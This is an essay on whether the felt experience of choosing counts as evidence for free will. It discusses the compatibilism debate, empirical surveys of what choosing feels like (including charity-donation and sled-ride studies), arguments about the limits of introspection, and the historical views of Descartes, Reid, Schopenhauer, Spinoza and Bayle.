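# The Experience of Choosing as Evidence for Free Will

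## What is someone claiming when they say they observe their own free will?

Free will is the capacity to choose among alternatives with the control needed for the choice to be one's own. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what that control requires and whether people have it. One of the oldest reasons for thinking they do is the experience of choosing. While people weigh two options, it seems up to them which one they take, and afterwards it seems that they could have taken the other. The dispute over whether this experience is evidence of anything is narrower than the one about free will as a whole, and it is hard to pin down because people who report the experience can mean quite different things by it.

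A small choice shows the differences. In *Phenomenal Abilities*, Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013) gave online participants fifty cents of real money to donate to one of two foundations, one protecting the American chestnut and the other an elm, both endangered trees. Before choosing, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether it felt as if they could choose either foundation. In the final sample for this version, 39 of 42 people agreed that it did.

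Take one of those 39, and suppose that she gives to the chestnut. If a friend asks what she observed about herself as she chose, she might give any of these answers, each more ambitious than the one before:

1. I was acting. The click was something I did.
2. I could have done either.
3. Nothing that happened before my choice settled what it would be.
4. No account in terms of events in me, however complete, could capture what I did.

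### What each claim adds

If someone claims only that she was acting, hardly anyone in the debate would deny it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) contrasts picking up a cup of coffee, which a person does, with the beating of her heart, which happens in her. Free choice requires action in this sense, but action is not enough, since someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint also acts.

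"I could have done either" is harder, because it has two readings. On the conditional reading, the donor would have given to the elm if she had wanted to. On the stricter reading, she could have given to the elm with everything up to that moment exactly as it was, including her fondness for chestnuts. The conditional reading may be too easy to satisfy. The same encyclopedia entry describes Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy or a black one, and she happily takes the black one. She would have picked up the blond one if she had wanted to, but she was unable to pick it up because she could not have wanted to.

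Neither reading of the claim means that the donor felt evenly torn. In another version of the experiment, people chose between the chestnut and a childhood cancer charity, and 43 of 50 again felt that they could choose either. Forty of those 43 finished the study, and 90 percent of the forty gave to the cancer charity, so a choice can feel open even when it is easy to predict.

Someone who claims that nothing settled the choice beforehand is denying determinism, at least for that choice. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Deery and colleagues explained it to their participants using the example of Mount St Helens. If determinism is true and the entire past up to 18 May 1980 were replayed, the volcano would erupt again on that day. Likewise, under determinism, if the past were replayed up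 to the donor's click, including her every thought, she would give to the chestnut again.

Even if determinism is true, her thinking about trees is among the causes of the donation, and if she had thought differently, she might well have given differently. Fatalism is a different doctrine, which holds that the outcome would come about whatever she thought. About a fifth of the participants confused determinism with fatalism at first, but most of them got it right after a correction.

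If the donor means "I could have done either" in the stricter sense, she is claiming that nothing settled her choice. The conditional sense leaves open whether anything did. Two people can therefore describe what they observed in the same words and disagree about whether it conflicts with determinism.

Her most ambitious answer targets reductive accounts of agency, on which an agent's acting consists wholly in events or states, such as beliefs, desires or brain processes, causing behaviour. A reductive account of the donor's action might be that her desire to help save the chestnut and her belief that this button would do it caused her finger to press. But they must cause it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives the example of an assassin's accomplice who wants to drop his cigarette because he believes that this is the signal to shoot. The thought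 so unnerves him that he drops it by accident. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he may not have acted at all. Spelling out the right causal route has proved very difficult, and some philosophers think this difficulty is fatal to reductive accounts.

A donor who gives the fourth answer thinks no such repair could succeed, because she herself brought the choice about, and her doing so did not consist of events in her causing it. Philosophers call this agent causation. Timothy O'Connor describes deciding in almost these terms in a passage reprinted in *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* (2026), a survey of the field. He considers going for a walk on an autumn evening and writes that the decision is "no mere vector sum of internal and external forces". He brings it about himself, in response to his reasons, and nothing that went before prefigured it, though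 he adds that this is how it seems.

The four answers run from least to most ambitious, but a more ambitious answer does not always imply the less ambitious ones. Many philosophers hold that some choices are undetermined but still explain them by events. On this view, the donor's reasons caused her choice, but given the same past, they might not have. A few philosophers hold instead that the agent herself causes her choices and could do so even in a determined world. So evidence against determinism is not automatically evidence against reductive accounts of agency, or vice versa.

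All four answers also draw on something other than the click itself. Agentive experience is what it is like to deliberate, choose and act. The donor comes to report on that experience through introspection, which is attention to her own current or very recent mental states. An experience is veridical when things are as it presents them. A straight stick half under water looks bent, so that experience is not veridical. If the donor experiences both charities as open to her, that experience is veridical only if both were open. Capes points out in *Libertarianism and Agentive Experience* that the feeling of freedom is not itself a belief. A person can have it while doubting that she chose freely, just as she can see the stick as bent while knowing it is straight.

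The donor's report can therefore be wrong in two ways. Her experience may misrepresent her choice. This worry underlies Horgan's question, in *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology*, of whether people really are the kind of agents they experience themselves to be. Or her experience may be accurate, but she may misdescribe it by reading into it a theory about causes that it doesn't contain.

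### Three questions and what an experience could bear on

When the donor says "I observed my free will," a listener may think she is answering one of several questions, whose answers are largely independent.

Compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about what free will requires. Compatibilists hold that free will is compatible with determinism, so the donor may have chosen freely even if the state of the world a thousand years ago, together with the laws of nature, fixed her choice. Incompatibilists deny this. Their best-known argument is that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the remote past and the laws of nature, and since we have no say over either, our acts aren't up to us. Compatibilists reply that this argument takes too strict a view of what a person is able to do.

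According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, whether determinism is true is a question for physics. The question remains open because quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations.

Whether anyone has free will is a further question. Libertarians, who are unrelated to the political doctrine of that name, say that people have it and that it requires some undetermined choices. Free will sceptics say that nobody has it. Hard determinists reach that conclusion from determinism, but Deery and Nahmias (2023) observe in *The Experience of Free Agency* that very few sceptics now argue this way. Most instead doubt that people have the further powers libertarians describe, or that such powers make sense.

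| Position | Is free will compatible with determinism? | Is determinism true? | Does anyone have free will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilist | Yes | Either way | Usually yes |
| Libertarian | No | No | Yes |
| Hard determinist | No | Yes | No |
| Other sceptics | Usually no | Often no view | No |

An experience of choosing could most plausibly be evidence about whether anyone has free will, but how much it would need to show depends on the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a compatibilist case for free will needs evidence that people are effective agents who mostly know what they are doing and why. The donor's experience looks like at least some evidence of that. An incompatibilist case also needs evidence of indeterminism at the right point between the donor's deliberating and her clicking.

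The experience could bear on whether determinism is true if it presented her choice as undetermined and there were reason to trust it on that point. Determinism is a claim about everything that happens, so one undetermined choice would refute it. It would be surprising if the experience of such a minor choice could do that. This doesn't prove that such evidence is impossible, but it is a reason to examine whether the experience presents the choice as undetermined at all.

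The experience of choosing is even less likely to show whether free will is compatible with determinism. Capes asks us to grant the libertarian that people sometimes experience their choices as undetermined, and that they are right. The donor would then have evidence that her choice was undetermined, but not that it had to be undetermined to be free. Many compatibilists think free will can exist with or without determinism, so they could accept her report. The experience would favour libertarianism over their view only if it presented indeterminism as a requirement of free will, and it is hard to imagine what such an experience would be like.

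Experience could still bear indirectly on whether free will is compatible with determinism. Deery and Nahmias note that the answer depends on how we define free will, and they think it plausible that people acquire the concept partly from their own experience of choosing. If choosing feels undetermined to nearly everyone, "free will" might have come to mean something that requires indeterminism. This seems a reasonable line of inquiry. But the donor still has not observed through introspection that free will and determinism conflict, and her reports count no more than a stranger's as evidence about the shared concept.

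### Undetermined is not yet free, and caused is not compelled

Being undetermined does not seem enough to make the donor's choice free. Suppose someone wires the two buttons to a radioactive atom, so that the chestnut gets the money if the atom decays within the next second and the elm gets it otherwise. On an indeterministic reading of quantum mechanics, nothing beforehand settles the result, and the donor does not control it. Now suppose a similar device is inside her head, operating between her weighing of the charities and her choice. The outcome is still undetermined, and it is hard to see how moving the device would give her any control over it.

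Shabo makes this challenge general in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, arguing that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish the undetermined actions they count as free from openly randomized outcomes that nobody would count as free. A related argument uses the replay again. Suppose the world is rewound a thousand times to the minute before the donor's choice, and she gives to the chestnut in about 700 replays and to the elm in about 300. Her character, reasons and deliberation up to that minute are the same every time. To many philosophers, the next replay looks like a draw from a lottery with those odds.

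Libertarians reply that control does not have to be in place before the choice, because the donor exercises it in choosing. They also reply that her love of chestnuts can explain why she gave to the chestnut, even if nothing explains why she did that rather than give to the elm. Philosophers still dispute whether these replies succeed. But both attribute the donor's control to her act of choosing or to the reasons she chose for, rather than to the mere absence of a determining cause. So even on the libertarian's account, observing that a choice was undetermined would not amount to observing that it was free.

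The opposite mistake is to treat every cause as a force. If a robber had made the donor give to the elm at gunpoint, or an irresistible urge had driven her to click, something would have compelled her. But if her own concern for chestnuts caused her choice, nothing opposed her will. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes held that a person is free when nothing stops him from doing what he has the will to do. Compatibilists still hold that coercion and brainwashing take away free will but that causation alone does not.

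Freedom from compulsion is probably not sufficient either. A person in the grip of hallucinations can do exactly what she wants without anyone stopping her, but few would say that she acts of her own free will. Incompatibilists can also accept that causes need not compel. Their more careful objection is that, if determinism is true, conditions sufficient for the donor's choice existed before she was born, so she is not its ultimate source.

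### Experience as evidence, and the reply from hidden causes

Those who treat the experience of choosing as evidence start from the principle that it is reasonable to take things to be as they seem unless there is a good reason not to. The philosopher C. A. Campbell reported in 1951 that, when he chose between two open possibilities, he was unable to doubt that the choice was his to make, "here and now, quite absolutely". He argued that we should accept this impression unless we have grounds for doubting it. Capes defends the weaker claim that the feeling of freedom gives belief in free will some support, which other evidence could outweigh or remove.

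The reply goes back at least to Spinoza, who wrote in the seventeenth century that people think themselves free because they are aware of their actions and unaware of the causes that determine them. The dispute was already old when the Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences made the evidence of self-consciousness the subject of a prize question in 1837. In its modern form, the reply is that the donor's experience could be the same even if mechanisms she cannot introspect had fixed her choice. Much of this depends on a distinction that Horgan draws in work that Deery and Nahmias discuss. The donor can tell by introspection that her experience does not present her choice as determined, but Horgan denies that introspection can establish that her experience presents the choice as not determined.

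## Does choosing feel undetermined?

Philosophers who describe their own choices mostly agree that something about choosing feels open, but they disagree about what. C. A. Campbell felt that it was entirely up to him which of two open options he took. John Searle similarly wrote in 1984 that in the middle of ordinary actions people sense that they "could be doing something else right here and now", with all other conditions the same. In 1960 Keith Lehrer wrote that the incompatibilist's description matched what he found by introspection, and that he could not believe others found anything different. His testimony carries some extra weight because, as Deery (2014) notes in *Is agentive experience compatible with determinism?*, he was a compatibilist and so had no theoretical motive for giving it. David Hume, another compatibilist, granted that people have an experience of this kind but called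 it false.

Adolf Grünbaum examined the same feeling in 1952 and described it as a feeling that he had acted on his strongest desire and could have acted otherwise if a different motive had prevailed. John Stuart Mill had said much the same in the previous century. This conditional reading of "I could have done either" is compatible with determinism, unlike the stricter reading that Campbell and Searle report.

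Daniel Dennett disagreed with both descriptions. He wrote in 1984 that people have to wait and see how they are going to decide, and that when a decision comes, "We do not witness it being made; we witness its arrival." He thought people believe in a moment of deciding because their theory of themselves calls for one, not because they have observed it. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and writer, similarly writes in his 2012 book *Free Will* that thoughts and intentions simply appear in the mind. Dennett was a compatibilist and Harris denies that anyone has free will, so even people who agree on this description can hold different theories.

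Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, complained that philosophers let their theories shape their introspection and then assume that other people's experience matches their own. Philosophers also pick different choices as their examples. Libertarians such as Robert Kane favour close decisions, in which a person feels torn to the end. Dennett preferred Martin Luther's "Here I stand; I can do no other", spoken by someone with no doubt left about what to do. The obvious remedy was to ask people who had less of a stake in the debate about their own experience of choosing.

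### Observers, students and flat-hunters

In 1927 the psychologist Honoria Wells published an early study of what choosing feels like, which was obscure until Nahmias and colleagues drew attention to it. Her six observers, including Wells herself, were all trained in introspection and familiar with the theories of the day. They learned the tastes of eight liquids, each labelled with a nonsense word. Then, in each of hundreds of trials, they chose one of two liquids to drink and immediately reported everything they had noticed since the pair appeared.

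In most of the reports, the observers described themselves as passive. One observer said that a liquid called Ziv "seemed to draw me", and another accepted a drink "rather than chose" it. When two liquids were about equally attractive or unpleasant, the observers reported confusion and discomfort, and one described "a great feeling of impotence". They felt most in control when they clearly preferred one of the two.

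The reports changed as the trials went on. Some observers mentioned that something in the choice was escaping them, and they were told to watch for it closely. They soon reported a "consciousness of action" and references to the self, terms they knew from the literature. Wells saw nothing wrong with this, since beginners at the microscope also miss things that trained observers see. Nahmias and colleagues reply that objects on a slide are there whether or not anyone notices them, whereas training might create the experience it teaches people to report. Because all six observers had the same training, their reports cannot show whether it revealed the experience or created it. The task may also have favoured passive reports, since people don't usually decide which flavours they like.

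In surveys Malcolm Westcott published in 1988, which covered seven kinds of situation, people reported feeling least free when deciding between two important and apparently equal options. This is awkward for libertarians who treat such close calls as the model of free choice, but it doesn't show that these choices feel determined. A person who is torn might feel both that nothing has settled her choice and that she has little control over what it will be.

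Nahmias and colleagues then put the philosophers' dispute directly to 96 undergraduates in introductory philosophy classes who had not yet studied free will. The students imagined or remembered a tough decision after which they thought "I could have chosen otherwise", and then picked the statement that best captured what they meant:

- 62 percent meant that they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as the considerations that came to mind or the desires they felt.
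- 35 percent meant that they could have chosen otherwise even if everything at the moment of choice had been the same.
- 3 percent meant neither.

Clearly more students chose the first answer, which is the compatibilist one, though more than a third sided with Campbell and Searle. A smaller survey about golf had a similar result. J. L. Austin had claimed that when he misses a short putt and says he could have holed it, he means that he could have done so in exactly the same conditions. Of 33 people who imagined missing such a putt, 24 percent chose that reading, and 43 percent said that something would have had to be different.

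Libertarians can question what the majority of students meant. Someone who thinks other considerations would have had to come to mind may also think it was up to her which ones did. Her answer would then sound compatibilist, but she would only be placing the undetermined moment earlier in her deliberation.

To study people while they were deciding, Nahmias and colleagues also asked twelve people to think aloud as they chose among three apartments, as if they were going to live in one the next year. They said things like "Hardwood floors — I like that", and nobody mentioned a self that stepped in to settle an undetermined choice. This is weak evidence that nobody felt such a thing, because people comparing apartments aloud talk about floors and washing machines and have no reason to add that they could still take a different one. The researchers allowed that the experience might be too thin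 to notice easily, or so normal that people overlook it.

### Explaining determinism first

Deery and colleagues thought the student survey had asked about the wrong moment and used terms that people might not understand. In their three studies, participants first reported whether a choice felt open, then learned what determinism is, and then judged whether their experience conflicted with it. In the versions that asked about the feeling, about 91 percent said they felt able to take either option.

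Only people who reported that their options were open went on to the lesson on determinism, which the researchers called "causal completeness" to avoid stray associations. The lesson used the replay of Mount St Helens and a replay of Barack Obama's choice of Joe Biden as his running mate. The researchers then used a true-or-false question to identify people who confused determinism with fatalism. To identify people who understood determinism too weakly, they used a second one about whether, under determinism, earlier events would make it the case that Obama has to decide on a soda with his dinner. Anyone who answered wrongly received a correction and a second try, and about 6 percent never passed.

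The participants who passed then rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement with a statement that determinism conflicted with what they had reported earlier. An average above the midpoint of 4 means they tended to agree that there was a conflict.

| Situation | Statement about what follows if determinism is true | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined sled ride, nearing a fork | The feeling that I could go either way is mistaken | 27 | 4.93 |
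| Imagined sled ride, many years ago | My claim that I could have gone the other way is mistaken | 45 | 5.24 |
| Imagined gift to one of two tree charities | I couldn't really have chosen differently | 35 | 5.60 |
| Real gift to one of two tree charities | Same | 37 | 5.78 |
| Real gift to a tree or a child cancer charity | Same | 40 | 5.85 |
| Real choice between two buttons, one paying five cents | Same | 41 | 5.34 |
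| Same buttons, but reporting uncertainty about which one pays | I knew for sure which one paid | 38 | 2.66 |

The first six averages are all significantly above the midpoint. Deery and colleagues conclude that, at least for the population they tested, Campbell and Searle described the experience correctly and Mill and Grünbaum did not.

The last row was meant to test a rival explanation, but it rules out careless answering better than it rules out that explanation. Some compatibilists hold that "I can choose either" means only that, for all I know, I will choose either. The average for this row was 2.66, well below the midpoint. It would have been high too if participants had simply agreed with every statement, or had thought that determinism conflicts with every feeling about the future, so they understood that determinism leaves room for ignorance. But the statement they rated was about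 not knowing which button paid, while the rival explanation is about not knowing which button one will choose.

### Why the surveys disagree

Deery and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference. The students were told to think "I could have chosen otherwise", so some may never have felt it. They were also remembering or imagining a past choice rather than facing one. And their decisions were hard, and saying "I could not have done otherwise" about a hard decision may express commitment. When Luther said that he could do no other, he may have meant that he would not recant unless his reasons changed. He could have meant that and still felt that the choice was up to him.

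Memory probably isn't the main reason. Deery and colleagues expected fewer incompatibilist answers about the sled ride many years ago than about the one in progress, but the two averages did not differ significantly. Both rides were imaginary, so real memories might give different results. The difficulty of the choice could still be the explanation, because none of their choices was difficult. One version had moral weight because it involved a cancer charity, but nearly everyone chose the charity over the tree.

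I think the wording explains more. The students said what they meant by "could have", whereas the later participants said what follows from determinism, just after a lesson in which determined decisions "have to" happen. Many compatibilists would reject that "have to", since they hold that causes need not compel. But participants who rejected it in the test were corrected, and those who rejected it again never reached the final question. A participant could easily get from "Obama has to decide to have a soda" to "I couldn't really have chosen differently" without consulting her experience at all.

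One person could even give the majority answer in both surveys without contradicting herself. Suppose the donor thinks she would have given to the elm only if she had cared about it more, so she chooses the compatibilist answer in the student survey. She then learns that, under determinism, everything before her choice, including what she cared about, meant she had to give to the chestnut. If the researchers now ask her, she may well agree that in that case she couldn't really have chosen differently.

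Two reviewers raised a related worry, that participants might understand "could" one way when describing the feeling and another when judging the conflict. Deery and colleagues answer that the sled study avoided that wording and still found a conflict. The reply is fair, but it rests on the weakest result. Only the version with the sled ride in progress asked people directly whether a feeling would be mistaken. That version had the smallest group and the lowest of the six averages, and its participants had first been given the same lesson.

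Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who led the two rival surveys, later wrote a review together in which they call the evidence extremely limited and say that it appears to support both sides. The surveys support the claim that most people feel able to take either option in a simple choice, and that many of them judge this feeling to conflict with determinism once someone has explained it to them. Neither survey shows that the choice felt undetermined before anyone raised the question.

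### Could an experience present a choice as undetermined?

Some philosophers doubt that any survey could find an experience of choice as undetermined, because they doubt that such an experience is possible. Capes quotes two of them. Richard Holton asks what it would be to experience an action as not causally determined and answers, "I have no idea how that could be the content of an experience." Tim Bayne compares the falsity of determinism to the date the Taj Mahal was completed, which a person looking at the building may know but doesn't see.

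Bayne (2008), in *The Phenomenology of Agency*, gives a more specific reason. To present the donor's choice as undetermined in the libertarian's sense, her experience would have to present it as undetermined by her earlier thoughts and desires, and also by any physical fact, including facts about her neurons that she has never heard of. It is not obvious that an experience can rule out so much. Bayne does not treat this as decisive. He thinks that people can experience causation, as when they see a bat send a ball flying. If so, perhaps they can also experience its absence.

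The philosopher Andrew Sims argued in 2018 that the experience of choosing need not contain a denial of anything to conflict with determinism. It would conflict if it presented more than one future as physically possible, since determinism allows only one. He draws on research suggesting that people see possibilities for action as well as objects, so that a person sees a cup as something she could pick up. Sims adds that someone who experiences an action as possible also experiences not doing it as possible, and that people probably experience several possible actions at once. If these are physical possibilities, then people experience more than one future as physically possible, and that experience is accurate only if determinism is false.

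This is a good answer to Holton, because "I could press either button" is much easier to imagine as part of an experience than "no physical fact determines which button I will press". The difficulty is the claim that the possibilities people perceive are possible given everything about the world at that moment. David Lewis pointed out that what a person can do depends on which facts we hold fixed. If we hold fixed only the facts about his larynx and brain, Lewis could speak Finnish, unlike an ape, but he could not if we also hold fixed that he had never learned the language.

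The donor's buttons are similar. Given the position of her hand and the layout of the screen, she can press either one, and this is compatible with determinism. If determinism is true and we also hold fixed her preferences, the state of her brain and the laws of nature, she can press only one. For Sims's conclusion to follow, the donor's experience must present both buttons as possible with all of these facts held fixed. Bayne's doubt then applies in a new form, because it is unclear how her experience could represent facts about her brain that she cannot perceive.

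### What introspection can settle

Terry Horgan thinks introspection alone can't settle the question. He distinguishes attending to an experience from judging what it is like. When someone attends to the redness she sees, she can hardly go wrong, and when she calls it "red" she almost never picks the wrong word. But to judge whether the feeling of choosing is compatible with determinism, she has to work out what would make that feeling accurate, and she can't do this just by attending to it.

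Horgan and Timmons (2022), in *Is Agentive Freedom a Secondary Quality?*, explain how people might miss Horgan's distinction between an experience that doesn't present a choice as determined and one that presents it as undetermined. A person looking at a closed box sees it neither as containing a cat nor as free of cats. The donor's experience may similarly include nothing about what caused her choice, and she could easily mistake this absence for an experience of the choice as uncaused.

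A second confusion, expecting every causal process to feel like a collision, can reinforce the first. When people watch one billiard ball strike another, they see a causal process unfold without anyone doing anything. Choosing doesn't feel like that, so it is easy to conclude that it doesn't feel like a causal process at all. But many causal processes seem nothing like billiards from the inside, including the brain's control of digestion and the signals that travel from brain to muscle when someone raises an arm. The donor's choice could be another such hidden process.

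Horgan and Timmons propose a test that readers can try on themselves. The reader first imagines making a choice while having an experience that doesn't indicate whether earlier states cause the choice. The reader then imagines making the same choice while having an experience that presents it as not caused by any earlier state. Horgan and Timmons hold that people cannot form a positive idea of the two experiences as feeling different. If so, the donor can't tell by introspection which of the two she is having.

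Shaun Nichols objects that people do not usually conclude that something is undetermined just because they do not experience its causes. People do not experience the causes that determine their headaches, but nobody concludes that headaches are undetermined. The comparison with billiards suggests a reply. A headache is something that happens to a person, whereas she experiences a choice as something she does. She may therefore contrast her choices with processes that unfold by themselves, and have no reason to do the same with her headaches.

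Deery objects instead that someone who is deciding looks ahead to her options, not back at what caused her state of mind. So even if the donor's experience includes nothing about causes, it may still present the future as branching into options she could really take. This is close to Sims's claim, and it raises the same question about which facts the experience holds fixed. If the branches are possible only in the sense that her hand and the buttons allow them, they are compatible with determinism, and it is doubtful that introspection can show that they are possible in any stricter sense.

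Deery and colleagues add that people's judgements about their own experience count as evidence until someone gives a reason to think they are systematically wrong. Horgan offers a reason based on how people use the word "free". People ordinarily call a choice free if nobody held a gun to the chooser's head and no addiction drove her. Horgan argues that merely asking whether freedom is compatible with determinism raises the standard, often without anyone noticing, so that no determined act could count as free. A person who asks this question while attending to her own choice will judge her experience by the raised standard. If he is right, the lesson on determinism in the charity studies may have changed what people would call an accurate feeling of freedom.

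Deery doubts that the standard has to rise. In an example by Harry Frankfurt, a neurosurgeon stands ready to take over Jones's brain if Jones is about to make the wrong choice. Jones makes the right choice on his own, so the surgeon does nothing. The story doesn't mention determinism, but people who hear it may still wonder whether Jones was free, since he had no alternative. So the worry that determinism removes freedom might come from applying the everyday concept of freedom competently rather than from a shift in its meaning.

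Horgan's argument about introspection also counts against Grünbaum, who claimed to find by careful attention that the feeling of choosing was compatible with determinism. Horgan agrees that the two are compatible, but argues for this indirectly. A hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards her needs to distinguish where she stands, which she can control, from the boulder, which she can't. It helps her if her experience marks this difference. It wouldn't help her any further if the experience also presented her choices as undetermined, so Horgan and Timmons see no reason for evolution to have produced an experience that does.

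This is a reasonable guess, but much weaker than the argument about introspection. Evolution could have produced the extra content as a by-product, and the surveys give some reason to think people have it. Horgan and Timmons also concede that their evidence from experience counts mainly against fellow compatibilists who accept that choosing feels undetermined. A libertarian can explain the same evidence by saying that real freedom is undetermined and that people experience it as it is. Horgan and Timmons answer the libertarian with arguments for compatibilism that do not come from experience.

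### An experience with two contents

If the surveys and Searle are right that choosing feels undetermined, and determinism is true, then people seem to be under an illusion every time they feel free to choose. Deery argues that this would blur an important difference. Someone who wakes at night might feel free either to switch on the light or to leave it off. They might feel the same if a drug had paralysed them without their knowing it, but then the feeling would be plainly wrong in a way that it isn't in the first case. Yet if the feeling is only one of having an undetermined choice, and determinism is true, it is equally wrong in both cases.

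His solution draws on David Chalmers's account of colour. A ripe apple looks as if a simple quality, redness, were spread over its skin. Physicists find no such quality there, so in one sense the experience is never accurate. But seeing a red apple still differs from hallucinating one, so Chalmers gives the experience two contents. The perfect content is that the apple has the simple quality. The ordinary content is that the apple has whatever property normally causes people to have such experiences, and real red apples do have that property.

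Deery suggests that the feeling of freedom could work the same way. Its perfect content would be that the choice is open in the libertarian's sense, which captures how choosing seems. Its ordinary content would be that the chooser has whatever properties are normally present when people feel free to choose. Even in a determined world, the feeling could be accurate in the ordinary sense on the first night, when these properties are present, and inaccurate on the second, when they are missing.

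The proposal accepts that choosing feels undetermined but denies that this would make the feeling worthless. How much the feeling is worth then depends largely on what is normally present when people feel free. If it is an ability to weigh reasons and act on them, the ordinary content describes something worth having. If it is mostly ignorance of what is about to happen, the feeling would be veridical in the ordinary sense, but the person would have little that anyone would call freedom. Deery requires the underlying properties to do the job of libertarian freedom well enough, but leaves it to later work to explain how they could.

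Horgan and Timmons think the comparison with colour fails earlier. Anyone who looks at an apple can tell that its colour seems to be a quality on its surface, so a theory of colour has to accept this and explain how the experience could still be useful. But nobody can tell in the same way that a choice seems undetermined, so they see no need to credit people with an experience that is always false in one respect and then add a second content to make up for the error.

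Deery has moved towards a different explanation. His *Why people believe in indeterminist free will* traces that belief to the way people simulate future possibilities to guide what they do. According to Deery and Nahmias, he now holds that the experience of choosing is compatible with determinism, but seems to conflict with it because of how such simulation produces the experience.

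## Can anyone be directly aware of a power to choose otherwise?

People who agree about how choosing feels can still disagree about whether anyone is directly aware of a power to choose otherwise. The Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences raised this issue in 1837 by offering a prize for the best answer to the question "Can the freedom of the human will be proved from self-consciousness?" Self-consciousness here is roughly what philosophers now call introspection. According to Steinsholt's *Arthur Schopenhauer Kan Menneskets frie Villie bevises af dets Selvbevidsthed?*, Arthur Schopenhauer, then a virtually unknown German philosopher, saw the announcement in a literary journal that April. He answered no in his essay, which was one of three entries and won the gold medal in January 1839.

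René Descartes had given the classic statement of the opposite view in his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644). He tried to doubt everything he could, even supposing that a powerful creator was deceiving him, and found that he could still withhold belief from anything that was not completely certain. He concluded that people grasp nothing more clearly than their own freedom. He also believed that God has preordained everything, and he admitted that he could not see how both could be true, but he thought it absurd to doubt the freedom he experienced within himself for that reason.

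Descartes observed himself withholding belief. To observe a power to choose otherwise, he would also have had to observe that he could have believed the same claim while having the same doubts, and it is not clear that he did.

Thomas Reid, the Scottish philosopher of common sense, is often grouped with Descartes, but Descartes claimed to be aware of freedom itself, while Reid denied that anyone is conscious of a power. People are conscious of what their minds do, Reid wrote, and they infer the power from that. By a free agent he meant someone with power over what he wills as well as over what he does. In his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), he argued that people have a natural conviction that they act freely, which they cannot help having. He thought this conviction must be part of the human constitution because it appears so early and so much of rational life relies on it.

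### Doing what one wills and willing otherwise

Schopenhauer begins his *Prize essay on the freedom of the will* (translated by Janaway, 2009) by calling freedom a negative concept, the absence of whatever hinders or restrains. A stream is free when no mountain or sluice holds it back, and a person is free in the ordinary sense when nothing stops her from doing what she wills. This sense doesn't help us ask whether her will itself is free, because the question would become whether she can will what she wills, then whether she can will to will it, and so on without end.

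Schopenhauer therefore took freedom of the will to be the absence of necessity. He called something necessary if it follows from a sufficient ground, such as a cause. The prize question is then whether a person can tell, by attending only to herself, if her acts of will follow from sufficient grounds.

*Necessity, responsibility and character* (Janaway, 2012) sets out the rest of the argument. A person who looks inward finds decisions, wishes, hopes, fears and other states that Schopenhauer counts as movements of the will. But what moves her will is something she perceives or thinks about, such as a friend's house or a warm supper. Looking inward shows her that she wills to go home, but not how the thought of supper is connected to her willing, so she cannot tell this way whether the connection is necessary.

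A person knows that she can do what she wills. If she had willed to turn left, she would have turned left, and likewise for right. If someone asks her whether she could equally well have *willed* either, Schopenhauer expects her to answer that her willing depends only on herself. He thinks this answer adds nothing, because she cannot distinguish herself from her will when she looks inward, so calling herself the source of her willing is like speaking of "an I of his I".

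Schopenhauer's most famous example is a man standing in the street at six o'clock with his day's work done. The man tells himself that he can go for a walk, go to the club, climb the tower to see the sunset, or even run out of the city gate and never come back. He thinks that all this is up to him, and that he is going home to his wife just as freely. Schopenhauer then imagines water reasoning that it can make high waves, rush downhill, shoot up as a fountain or boil away, but is staying in the pond of its own free will.

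The water can do everything it lists, given a storm, a steep bed or enough heat. It mistakenly leaves out these conditions and concludes that it could do any of these things now, in a still pond. The man makes the same mistake. He would go to the theatre if he wanted to enough, but when he drops the "if", this begins to sound like a truth about what he could do with his wants exactly as they are.

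The example shows how easily the two claims can be confused, but it does not show that the man is determined to go home. Schopenhauer argued for that separately. Like Kant, he held that we can know without relying on experience that every event in the observable world follows necessarily from a cause. He added that causes operate with the same necessity in stones, plants, animals and people. Both arguments are open to question, but his answer to the prize question does not depend on them. If introspection cannot settle whether an act of will is necessary, it cannot prove that the will is free.

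The comparison with water may seem too simple, since water does not weigh options. Schopenhauer granted that people can act on thoughts about absent things and call up their motives repeatedly before deciding, and he called this a "relative freedom". But he described deliberation as a battle in which the strongest motive finally drives the others off the field. Janaway thinks this would be "wildly off the mark" as an account of what deliberating is like, because people feel that they make their decisions. He suggests that Schopenhauer meant to correct that feeling rather than describe it.

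Schopenhauer still trusted people's inner certainty that they are the doers of their deeds, although he held that they are really responsible for their character. Janaway asks why the same experience should be reliable about responsibility when it misleads people about causes. This is a serious problem for Schopenhauer's ethics, but his answer to the Society does not depend on solving it.

### The stone, the weathervane and the needle

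Schopenhauer's speaking water had several predecessors. The best known is in a letter that Spinoza wrote in 1674, answering a critic who had appealed to consciousness much as Descartes did. The critic asked who could deny, without contradicting his own consciousness, that he can want to write or not want to. Spinoza replied by imagining a stone that someone has set in motion. If the stone could think and knew that it was striving to keep moving, it would believe that it was completely free and kept moving only because it wanted to.

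Spinoza thought that people likewise believe they are free because they know what they do but not what causes it. In the *Ethics*, he gives the example of a drunk man who thinks he is speaking freely but, once sober, wishes he had kept quiet. This example is in one way more telling than the stone, because the man can later recognise a cause he missed at the time.

The stone has only one desire and never considers stopping, so the example shows at most how a being could mistakenly feel that it moves by its own will, not how it could mistakenly feel able to choose between options.

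Pierre Bayle's weathervane, from the early eighteenth century, comes closer. Whenever the wind is about to turn the vane, something also gives it a desire to turn that way. Because the vane knows nothing about winds, it would think that it turned itself to satisfy its desires. It would also remember having turned in every direction, which would be good evidence that it "can" point north or south, even though the wind determines where it points at any moment.

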